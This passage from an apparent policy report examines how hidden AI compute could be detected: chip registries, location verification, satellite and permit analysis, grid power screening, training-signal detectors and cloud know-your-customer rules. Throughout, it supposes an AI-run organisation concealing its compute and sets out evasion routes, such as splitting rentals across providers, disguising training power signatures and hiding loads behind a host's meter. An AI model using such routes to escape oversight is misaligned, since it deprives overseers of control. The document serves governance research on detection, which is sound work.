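A registry of serial numbers and owners would give inspectors a record to check a site's chips against. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS pick chips from it at random and order their owners to deliver them to a US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. An owner whose chips were in China would struggle to comply. The burden on honest owners looks small, since one study of 1,056 data centre chips found that operators already replace about 0.45% of them a year. The embassies would need secure storage and staff trained to spot a genuine serial number on the wrong chip. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) considers registries feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen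 plants made the most advanced generations of chips in 2023. Covering resold chips would still depend on foreign governments and resellers.

Location verification would use the chip itself to provide evidence of where it is. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that takes t seconds puts the chip within ct/2 of the server, where c is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, or about 1,000 if the signal travels through optical fibre. Someone who controls the network can add delay to hide where a chip is. If the verifier's distance estimate assumes slower internet routes, a private fibre line can also make a chip seem closer than it is.

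Researchers have built a rudimentary prototype of location verification for the H100, and Nvidia is developing a version that should appear first on its Blackwell chips. In March 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill to require location verification on exported AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5–12.5 million a year. Ansari cites the same underlying study for a total below $1 million over several years. Either sum is trivial compared with the value of the chips. The method works only once the chips are installed and connected, so it would not detect chips diverted from a warehouse until someone switched them on.

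### How the chips do on the six tests

AI chips meet the test of having few sellers or passages more clearly than anything in the Libyan order did, but only until the finished servers reach resellers. The seller and the customs offices both keep records that the buyer does not control. Outsiders can see some of these records, which is how journalists could find imports after Nvidia's stated ban. Sales records are harder to get, and the Commerce Department did not ask for Nvidia's until the year after it opened its investigation.

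AI chips are sold by large firms with named officers and a great deal to lose, but the company receiving them may be an office with two employees. As with any physical good, the seller can refuse to supply a chip until it is delivered. After that, no one can switch it off remotely, and Ansari rates hardware off-switches as still needing research and development. Inspectors can still check that delivered chips are in the right rack, but they can't tell from this what the chips compute.

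An AI-run organisation that owned chips would leave many of the same traces as one that owned other physical goods. It would need a delivery address, somewhere to install the servers and people to look after them. If it had to hide the purchase, it would also need accomplices, who could inform on it. The alleged Super Micro scheme, for example, used people to place orders and to deceive inspectors in person.

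### Small buyers and renters

A buyer of a few servers would probably escape notice without hiding anything. A US buyer who buys domestically exports nothing, so no one files an export declaration. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing identity checks only for customers who buy more than a certain number of chips a year, and they leave BIS to choose the number. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight sets of proposals for international AI agreements, excluding consumer graphics cards from their analysis. Four of the eight set thresholds, and the strictest would monitor clusters equivalent to 16 or more H100s, while a standard server holds eight. A registry of every AI chip would work at any scale because it would track each chip from the factory, but it would record who owned the chip, not who was using it.

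That matters most for an organisation that rents, because it never appears in the sales records. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent commercially. The buyer on record for those chips is the cloud company. One exception is a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register on chip exports to China, which requires licence applicants to list remote users who are located in China, Russia or a few other countries, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The company receiving the chips must also screen its remote users. Renters with no tie to those countries do not have to be listed.

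## Can data centres and their electricity use be detected from outside?

Running chips that are missing from sales records still takes a building, a lot of electricity and a way to get rid of heat, and outsiders can observe all three. An AI-run organisation would leave these traces itself if it had its own servers, but if it rented them, its traces would be only a small part of those from its provider's site. Detection depends mostly on size, because a very large data centre is hard to mistake for anything else, while a small one can pass for an ordinary business.

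### What can be seen from above

According to its *Methodology*, the research group Epoch AI recognises data centres in satellite images by a combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. A warehouse may be just as big, but according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, it usually has only trucks and loading areas around its edges.

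Cooling equipment is the best clue, but it becomes less distinctive as sites shrink. Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of three sizes. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, enough to need cooling towers or large chillers, yet it can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so an array of cooling towers beside such a small building is unusual. A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

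Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at around 10 megawatts. They tested this mainly with a program that classifies satellite images, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it. Four misses are weak evidence for a limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think a determined operator might be able to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

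Satellite images are better for following construction than for finding an unknown site. In April 2025 Khazna, a data centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its Ajman site were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were still unfinished in images from earlier that month, and judged that the steelwork was still only nearing completion in August. It acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

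A thermal camera on a drone or aircraft can show whether a data centre's equipment is running, because working turbines and cooling units are hot. An ordinary photograph rarely shows this.

Permits provide details that images can't. In the US, data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel backup generators pollute. The application gives the number and capacity of the generators, and often a site plan, an address and the owner's name. Operators usually install enough generators to power the whole site at peak demand, so the generators' total capacity indicates how much power the site will use, although the largest AI sites often have much less backup than this. Many, but not all, local authorities publish these documents online, and operators can change their plans after filing.

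### Epoch AI's catalogue

Epoch AI combines these sources in a public catalogue of large AI data centres. When it doesn't know how many chips a site holds, it counts the cooling units and estimates the capacity of each from its type, its size and its fans. It then calculates the power that the computing equipment can draw, which it calls IT power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

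The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI then estimates the compute from the kinds of chips the owner was buying at the time.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. But using the same method, Epoch AI at first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too high for its size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Epoch AI now expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

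Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described a catalogue of 13 large American sites. The catalogue now lists 96 sites, which together have 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, or 19.6 gigawatts with cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI estimates that on 3 December 2026 it covered 46% of the world's deployed AI compute, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 study put coverage at 15%, using a 2025 version of the catalogue, so the share of compute with a known location has at least doubled if the true figure is within the new range. Epoch AI located the sites mostly through public documents and commercial satellite images.

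Most of the sites Epoch AI lists are in the US. It says it probably misses many data centres under 100 megawatts, which could together hold significant compute. Large ones can also be hard for it to assess. For example, Amazon's standard building can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside.

### The turbines in Memphis

Images can also contradict an operator's paperwork. In 2024 xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk and now part of SpaceX, opened a data centre called Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. The local grid could not yet supply enough power, so the company brought in gas turbines, and in January 2025 it applied for a permit for 15 of them. Aerial photographs published later that year in the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* (2025) showed 35 turbines,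 with a combined capacity of 422 megawatts.

Local officials maintained that only 15 turbines were running. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2025) responded with thermal images in which nearly all the turbines at the site were hot, and Gas Outlook put the number of hot turbines at 33. The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group that had helped bring xAI to the city, said in *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* that a new substation was supplying 150 megawatts and that the temporary turbines were being removed. The county permitted 15 turbines in July, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

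The same thing happened on a larger scale across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where turbines power a second data centre, Colossus 2. Pallone (2026), a senior Democrat in the House of Representatives, gave the counts in a letter to Musk. In August 2025 a consultant told the state regulator that the company planned to have 16 temporary turbines. Eleven days later there were 18 on site, and by June 2026 there were at least 60. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, found nearly the same total in the regulator's emails. Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* reports that journalists had already filmed turbines running there with a thermal drone in late January, almost two weeks after the federal environmental regulator repeated that the turbines needed a permit in advance.

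xAI argues that turbines on trailers are mobile sources of pollution, which can run for up to a year without a permit. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, has sued xAI. *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims* (Jones, 2026) reports that in October a judge refused the US Justice Department's request to dismiss the case but had not decided whether xAI broke the law. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that xAI's request to dismiss the case also failed.

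The images corrected the record, but they did not stop the company from adding turbines. The site was also famous, so the photographers knew where to fly, just as the officers who followed the BBC China knew which ship to watch.

### Sixteen chips on an electricity meter

A site that buys its power from the grid shows up in the utility's meter readings. Outsiders can't photograph these readings, but most of the data already exist, since about 85% of American commercial meters record consumption at least hourly. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as sites get smaller, meter readings will become less useful at about the same sizes as satellite images do. They note that there are perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts in the world, while a site drawing 100 kilowatts is one of millions of mid-size business customers.

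Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, is more hopeful about small sites. The paper starts with 16 H100s, the strictest of the proposed treaty thresholds. These chips fill two servers, each rated at 10.2 kilowatts. Real jobs use about 80% of the rated power, so the servers draw roughly 16 kilowatts. Cooling adds 30% to 110%, and Parshall assumes 60%, for a total of about 26 kilowatts. An average American household draws 1.2 kilowatts, so the servers and their cooling use about as much electricity as 20 homes.

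A load like this would be hard to miss in a house. It would use at least half the capacity of the transformer that serves the street, and the house would probably need a second air conditioner running all year.

A load of 25 kilowatts is not unusual for a business, since around 943,000 of America's 5.9 million commercial buildings average more than that. Chips training a model stand out because their load is so steady. Engineers measure steadiness with the load factor, which is the average load divided by the peak. Most businesses close at night and have a load factor of about 0.5, whereas chips training a model run day and night and have a load factor close to 1.

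Parshall looked for buildings that average at least 50 kilowatts and have a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. In a collection of real meter readings, 6 of 796 buildings qualified, compared with only about 8 of 492,000 in a national model. At the rate found in the real readings, about 3,700 of the 492,000 would qualify. Inspectors could work through even this longer list, but it leaves out industrial sites and would probably grow if the threshold were 26 kilowatts, because smaller buildings are more numerous. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that telephone exchanges and businesses with a lot of refrigeration also have steady loads.

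Two things could make an AI-run organisation harder to find than this suggests. Parshall assumes the chips are training a model, but an organisation that mostly runs existing models may have busy and quiet hours. Newer chips also need less power for the same work. One air-cooled server with eight Nvidia B200 chips supplies about as much compute as 18 H100s and draws about 18 kilowatts, including cooling.

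### The thefts in British Columbia

Utilities already search for loads smaller than this. On 90 occasions, Sacramento's municipal utility sent police lists of addresses with high electricity use, to help find cannabis growers. Court filings indicate that by 2023 its threshold had fallen to an average of 3.8 kilowatts, about a seventh of Parshall's figure for 16 chips.

The most useful precedent is in British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates from police records that the lamps at each site drew 20 to 32 kilowatts, which implies 3,000 to 4,800 sites, or perhaps 1,200 to 1,700 if ventilation and cooling are included. The provincial utility, BC Hydro, measured the electricity that entered each feeder, the line from a substation to a neighbourhood. It then subtracted what the customers' meters had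 recorded and an allowance for heat lost in the wires. If a lot was still missing, someone on that line was probably stealing it, and the utility sent a crew to look. By December 2015 it had 9,116 measuring points, mostly devices that were already on its grid.

BC Hydro credits its smart-meter programme with cutting electricity theft by more than 80%. Feeder measurements can explain only part of that drop, because theft had been falling since 2012 and the utility began using them only in late 2014. The earlier reductions came from smart meters and from analysis of individual meters and transformers.

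The thefts show that a utility can find thousands of hidden loads of about the right size, but BC Hydro had a strong reason to look, because theft was costing its customers about $100 million a year. Its feeder method also detects only electricity that nobody pays for. An AI-run organisation that paid its bills would cause the utility no loss, and Parshall accepts that a utility would screen for such customers only if a regulator asked it to. In the US, screening businesses may be legally easier than screening homes, because courts limit searches of commercial premises less strictly.

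### Behind a larger customer's meter

All of this depends on the chips having their own meter. If they share one with a factory or a large office, the utility sees only the combined load, and 26 kilowatts can fall within the host's normal variation. Parshall assumes that a cluster will go unnoticed if the host averages at least five times as much power. About 235,000 American sites are big enough to hide 16 H100s in this way. Meter readings can then only narrow the search, and someone has to visit the remaining sites.

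The number of visits needed depends on the accepted chance of missing every hidden cluster. If k clusters are spread among N possible hosts and inspectors visit n hosts at random, that chance is about (1 − n/N)^k. Parshall sets it at 5% and allows the inspectors two years.

| Size of the covert training run (operations) | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year, if every visit finds what is there | Inspections a year, if half the visits miss it |
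|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | about 24,100 | about 48,200 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | about 2,650 | about 5,300 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | about 270 | about 530 |

For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. A larger training run is easier to detect because it needs more sites, and inspectors have to find only one.

By the same formula, inspectors looking for a small organisation with only one hidden cluster would have to visit 95% of the possible hosts, or about 112,000 a year for two years. Parshall's method is designed to find large training projects that have been split into small pieces, not an AI-run organisation with two servers in the back of a factory.

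The table's figures may also be too optimistic, because they depend on the utility noticing, in the first stage of the search, every cluster that uses more than a fifth of its host's power. When Parshall added an artificial 16-chip load to 804 real meter records, a simple check for a lasting rise in monthly consumption missed 17% to 26% of the clusters above that threshold. Returning the missed sites to the list for inspection would almost double the number of inspections for 16-chip clusters. Better screening might catch these sites, but Parshall has not yet measured how well the alternatives work.

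### Recognising what the chips are doing

A power meter at a known data centre may also show what kind of work is being done inside. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a regular cycle in the power drawn during training. About once a second, many chips calculate at the same time and draw a lot of power, then exchange their results and draw less. When a data centre runs existing models for users, requests arrive at irregular times, so its power use lacks this regular cycle.

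The rhythm in a training run's power use drifts as chips overheat or a slow component delays the rest, so a detector set to one fixed frequency soon loses it. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that tracks a signal as its frequency changes. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, many more than an ordinary smart meter takes.

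They also tested eight ways an operator might try to disguise the signal. The most effective hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small-scale tests, this disguise made training take roughly two to four times as much compute.

Kimpson and colleagues simulated all the power readings because they had no measurements from a real facility with many chips. Other equipment that switches on and off in a similar cycle can also trigger the detector. Parshall combined power logs from real jobs with recordings from real campus grids, and found that a job that is obvious on its own building's meter can be invisible a few levels further up the network.

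The method would help to enforce a limit on training, but it would be of little use for detecting an AI-run organisation. Such an organisation would run existing models, which Kimpson and colleagues treat as the innocent alternative to training.

### Training spread over many sites

A developer may not need one large building, even for training. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) finds, using a simulation based on published experiments, that a developer could train large models across many small sites, although the cost rises steeply with the size of the run. Rahman therefore recommends measures that don't rely on finding buildings, including chip tracking, forensic accounting and protection for whistleblowers.

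*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar view. It treats finding hidden data centres and checking declared ones as separate tasks, and it rates satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods such as whistleblowing, staff interviews and intelligence work.

A dispersed project is most likely to be exposed by the people who work at or visit its sites. Parshall estimates that 130 small sites would need at least one or two full-time technicians. Electricians, internet installers and the hosts' own staff might also notice unusual equipment. Khan's network also risked being exposed by people who came into contact with it.

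### Who is inside

Finding a data centre doesn't reveal who is using it, and the names on official documents may not help much. The air permit for xAI's Memphis turbines went to CTC Property LLC, and the Mississippi lawsuit names a subsidiary, MZX Tech LLC. Companies set up separate entities for many ordinary reasons, and in this case it was publicly known that xAI was behind them. A less famous company that used such an entity would be much harder to identify.

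Data centre projects are often kept secret even from local politicians. NPR (2024) reported that the Memphis councilwoman whose district contains the xAI site had not been told about the project, and that other council members found out the night before the announcement or that day. The mayor and representatives of the local and state utilities did know. At the press conference, the head of the local chamber of commerce refused to give the site's location, citing "global security concerns". Confidentiality can continue once a site is running. When xAI paused work on a promised water-recycling plant in 2026, the project manager said he couldn't comment because he was "under a strict gag order", according to Pallone's letter.

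Tenants are even harder to trace. Epoch AI says that even with a perfect analysis of a data centre, it is sometimes unsure who uses the site and how much of it they use, because AI companies often keep their rental deals secret. It knows the main users of some of the largest sites. For instance, Amazon owns the New Carlisle campus in Indiana, and the catalogue lists Anthropic alongside Amazon.

Neither satellite images nor the utility's meter would reveal a small tenant, even one that worked there for a year and then left. Colossus 2 holds the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, so a customer renting 16 in a data centre of that size would use about one part in 70,000 of its computing capacity. That is far less than the error in Epoch AI's estimates of a site's power, which can easily be tens of per cent.

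## Who can see who is renting compute, and what it is used for?

A customer's use of 16 rented chips cannot be seen from outside the data center, but the provider that owns the chips has an account in the customer's name and sends it a bill. Anyone who wants to identify the customer has to start with the provider. What they can learn depends on what the provider records, how carefully it checks its customers, and whether the law entitles them to ask.

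### What a provider knows without looking for it

A new customer gives the provider a name, an email address and a means of payment. For a small order paid by card, the provider may ask for little else. A company that wants hundreds of chips usually has to sign a contract, which means dealing with the provider's sales and credit staff.

The provider's systems record which machines a customer reserves and when it starts and stops using them, because the bill depends on this. Network equipment logs how much data goes in and out and the internet addresses at the other end. These addresses may not show where the customer is, since it can connect through a relay in another country. Avellar and Grunewald say an auditor would want the provider's allocation logs, billing records and usage figures, along with power readings if the provider has them.

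How much a provider can learn about a customer's work depends on the service. Some customers rent a whole machine and install their own operating system, so the provider can see little more than power draw and network traffic. Others rent part of a machine that the provider's software divides among several customers. That software could in principle read a customer's memory, but contracts and privacy law normally stop the provider from doing so. The provider knows most when it also runs the customer's software, such as a ready-made AI model. Customers usually encrypt their traffic with any of these services, and confidential computing also encrypts the memory.

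A provider's file on a small AI-run organisation might therefore show that a company with a valid card rented 16 H100s for nine months and paid about $525,000, at Heim and Egan's price of $5 per chip-hour. The file would not show whether a person or an AI system placed the order.

### Know-your-customer checks for compute

Banks have to establish who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed similar duties for companies that rent out compute. Government and industry would agree on an amount of compute that only developers of the most advanced models need, and revise it as the technology changed. Providers would check the identity of customers renting more than that amount, keep records of their use and report high-risk ones to the government. Egan and Heim also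 wanted other countries to adopt the scheme, because otherwise customers could rent in countries without it.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) proposed four roles for compute providers: securing customers' AI systems against theft, keeping records that policymakers could use, verifying what customers said about their work, and enforcing rules by cutting off customers who broke them. Heim and colleagues argued that providers could do much of this with information they already had. They thought a provider could estimate from usage data alone how much compute a job had used and whether it was training a model or running one.

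In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of all their foreign customers and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement was based on an executive order that was rescinded in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

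Cloud companies objected that the checks would be expensive and that foreign customers would move to rivals outside American law. Privacy advocates objected that people would have to hand over identity documents to host an ordinary website, which would end anonymous hosting.

The privacy objection is stronger against the Commerce Department's proposal than against Egan and Heim's scheme. The department wanted to identify every foreign customer, whereas Egan and Heim would exempt anyone below their threshold. But a threshold high enough to exempt ordinary users would also exempt most AI-run organisations, if they rent a few dozen chips to run existing models. A scheme that caught them would have to check a very large number of innocent customers.

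### The rule of November 2026

Commerce's next attempt aimed more narrowly to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they were not allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) interim final rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's aim as bringing remote access further into line with the controls on physical shipments. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, rather than BIS.

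The rule regulates the supply of chips rather than the rental of compute. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they know that the chips will serve certain customers. These customers are companies that already needed a licence to buy such chips because they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement applies when a data centre gives them a "significant" amount of compute, directly or through someone else. An operator can't avoid it just by renting to a reseller if it knows that the reseller serves such customers.

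This let BIS keep most of its older position that renting out compute is not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that the rule materially narrows that position without entirely overturning it.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure that US export rules use for chips. One H100 has about 15,800, so the threshold comes to about 760 H100s:

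12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

That is 95 standard servers of eight H100s each, or about 42 servers of the newer B200s.

| Amount of compute | H100s | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest limit in the proposed AI treaties | 16 | 2% |
| Largest order that usually needed no negotiation in 2023 | 512 | 67% |
| The rule's threshold | 760 | 100% |
| Training run of 10²⁶ operations in 60 days | 48,000 | 63 times |

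A customer that stayed just below the threshold would need more than ten years to complete the training run in the last row. But if a few dozen chips can run one copy of a model, as Sastry and colleagues estimated, the same customer could run about 20 copies at once, which would be a sizeable workforce for an AI-run organisation. The organisation could also rent any amount of compute without triggering the rule if neither it nor its parent had its headquarters in one of the listed countries.

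An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer over several of its own linked buildings. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule adds up compute across "linked data centers", meaning sites that are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The law firm advises companies with several sites to check whether the rule might count them together, and to consider keeping compute for Chinese customers separate. How the rule treats several customers in one building is less clear. BIS's explanation refers to compute for "an entity" in one sentence and for "companies" in another, so if an operator rents 100 H100s to each of ten Chinese firms, it is unclear whether those chips are counted separately or together.

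### What an operator has to know

The licence requirement depends on "knowledge", which has the same broad meaning here as in other export rules. Chip exporters have to judge whether the requirement applies when they ship, though they may never deal with the data centre's tenants. If the data centre later starts serving listed customers above the threshold, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, needs the licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale. The duty therefore falls on the company that has the customer accounts and bills.

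The rule also requires chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls them. So a form of know-your-customer check for compute is now required by law, although its main purpose is to establish where a customer's owners are based. A provider can meet this requirement without learning what the customer does or who makes its decisions.

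One exemption does depend on how the customer uses the chips. The requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as the software an online shop uses to suggest products. The same chips can run a recommender and later train a language model, and an online retailer may well want to do both. To rely on the exemption, an operator needs to know what its customer is running.

Operators that were already serving listed customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a foreign data centre that expects to need Nvidia's next chips. Even if BIS cannot inspect the operator's customer records, it can make it hard for the operator to buy more hardware.

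The industry can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold and how the rule adds up compute across sites. The law firm also calls some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies "contestable". Many operators made these deals when BIS, in its published opinions, treated cloud computing as outside its rules.

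The rule partly addresses the old objection that customers would leave for foreign providers. It also applies to American chips in foreign data centres, whoever owns the building, and to those built into foreign-made equipment, however small their share of its value. To avoid the rule, a customer would have to find a provider with no American chips, and Huawei, the obvious alternative chip supplier, produces only a small fraction of Nvidia's output.

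### The gaps that remain

The condition applies to chips exported, re-exported or transferred abroad, so it does not appear to cover a data centre inside the US, even one that rents its chips to a company in Shanghai. Closing that gap probably requires a power to regulate the rental service itself.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS that power where remote access to advanced compute threatens national security or foreign policy. Avellar and Grunewald list a House bill from April 2025 and a Senate bill from December 2025. Congress was still considering the proposal in July 2026. BIS already has some authority over services. For example, Americans may need a licence to help train an AI model for a company based in an arms-embargoed country if they know the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

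For chips that go to China itself, the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires a list of remote users, which puts customers' names in a government file before the chips leave. Under the November rule, the names mostly stay with the data centre unless it applies for a licence.

### Auditing how much each customer uses

A limit on rentals is hard to enforce if only the provider knows how much it has rented out. Avellar and Grunewald propose "compute provisioning audits", in which providers would report each large customer's total use to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. The provider would calculate the total like this:

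compute = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the job achieves. If 760 H100s, each with a peak of just under 10¹⁵ operations per second, ran for 30 days at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 8 × 10²³ operations. The provider would then check this total against the chip-hours it had billed. If it had not measured utilisation, it could assume a standard figure or estimate it from power use, but the total could then be far from the true figure for a customer whose chips often sat idle.

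Avellar and Grunewald rate these audits as moderately effective and relatively intrusive. They would limit them to heavy users in places where a restricted use is likely. They also suggest comparing a customer's declared purpose with the line of business listed in company registers and annual reports, but rate this check low because someone can set up a front company in an industry that needs a lot of compute. An AI-run software company wouldn't need a front, since its declared line of business would be true.

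Audits at one provider can't show what a customer rents from another. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected operators and stay below the November threshold at all of them. Avellar and Grunewald therefore think providers would have to share information about customers, as American banks do to detect fraud. The banks match indicators across institutions. Cloud companies would have to match accounts that might be under three different company names, and each company would have to work with competitors that would like to know who its customers are.

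Seferis and Fist argue that a training run split between providers can also be detected if each provider can reliably recognise the part on its own machines (cited in Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). An organisation that runs existing models could divide its work more easily. Separate copies of a model don't need to exchange results constantly, as the chips in a training run do, so the organisation's accounts could look like those of several small, unrelated businesses.

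### Telling training from other work

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a provider could recognise AI training without reading anything belonging to the customer. Nvidia chips have built-in counters for physical quantities such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Reading them once a second doesn't measurably slow the chip down. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of these readings during about 1,400 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Some runs trained AI models, some ran existing ones, and others did unrelated work such as rendering video or mining cryptocurrency.

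A program trained on labelled runs distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It misclassified about 3% of samples of other work as training. The cut-off is adjustable, and Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator would accept more false alarms to catch every training run, while a provider would prefer not to accuse paying customers.

The method works because training a model on a given amount of text takes roughly three times as much computation as running the model on it. Running a model takes one pass through it. Training adds a second, backward pass, which works out how each of the model's internal values should change and takes about twice as much computation as the first. A customer can spread the extra work out over time but can't avoid it.

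Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training as something else and retraining the program to recognise the disguises. It detected every disguise it had already been trained on, but results on unfamiliar ones were more mixed. It caught between 43% and 87% of the hardest, which came from an imagined customer who had studied an earlier version of the program. Training spread over several chips in one server was much easier to detect, with detection rates of at least 99.6%. This is encouraging for detecting large training runs, which need many chips, although the tests used at most eight chips in one machine.

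The readings also have to be genuine. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer controls its own programs but not the provider's operating system, so the customer can't falsify the readings. A customer that rents a whole machine and installs its own operating system may be able to falsify them. If a regulator suspects the data centre's owner, it would need chips with tamper-resistant counters and signed readings, which Rahman and Tajdari leave others to design.

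This method protects privacy much better than reading customers' files, and it partly addresses the objection that monitoring would expose trade secrets. But it has the same limit as Kimpson and colleagues' power-meter method, because an AI-run organisation would mostly run existing models. Even a program that could recognise a running language model would not show whether the model was drafting emails for a manager or had replaced the manager.

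Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a growing share of AI capability comes after training, from giving a model more compute while it runs or connecting it to tools and other models. For instance, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several tests by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. They therefore want oversight of cloud deployment as well as of the models themselves, though they admit that some of the practical, legal and technical obstacles may be insurmountable.

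### How hidden rentals came to light

Known cases of hidden or disputed cloud use suggest that the first clue rarely comes from the provider. In August 2024 Reuters reported on more than 50 tender documents that Chinese institutions had posted in public databases. One showed that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000), through an intermediary, on an Amazon cloud account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips, which it could not have imported. At $5 per chip-hour, that would have rented eight H100s for about a month. The rental was legal at the time and far too small to attract attention. Reporters learned of it because the university was a public body that published its purchases, which a private company would have no reason to do.

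A larger rental left physical traces. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives. The drives held data for training an AI model on about 300 rented Nvidia servers in a Malaysian data centre. If each server held eight chips, the rental covered about 2,400 chips, well above the new threshold if they were H100s or better. The engineers' employer had first signed the rental through a subsidiary in Singapore. It later set up a Malaysian company with local directors, so a provider that checked only the name on the contract would have found a Malaysian customer. Carrying the drives by hand avoided a huge transfer over the network, but the engineers had to take them across a border, where they could have been noticed.

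### Microsoft's review of an Israeli military customer

A provider can know who its customer is without knowing what the customer is doing. In August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with people at the company and in Israeli intelligence.

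In May 2025, Microsoft said it had reviewed the Israeli military's use of its technology and found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI products to harm people in Gaza. It also said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. After the Guardian's report, it ordered a second review. In September, it announced that it had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. It then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions.

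Microsoft said that it did this without reading any of the customer's content. The reviewers used Microsoft's business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages between staff. This supports Heim and colleagues' argument that a provider can verify a good deal from information it already has. But Microsoft had those records all along and examined them for this purpose only when a leak prompted it to.

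The cut-off also came late. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data, as much as 8,000 terabytes, out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, weeks before Microsoft disabled the services.

### Funnull and resold cloud capacity

When an end user buys through a reseller, the provider may not have that user's name. Funnull, a company based in the Philippines, bought internet addresses in bulk from major cloud providers and resold them to criminals, who used them to host fake investment websites. Victims in the US reported losses of more than $200 million. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Funnull in May 2025 and linked it to most of the cryptocurrency investment scam sites reported to the FBI.

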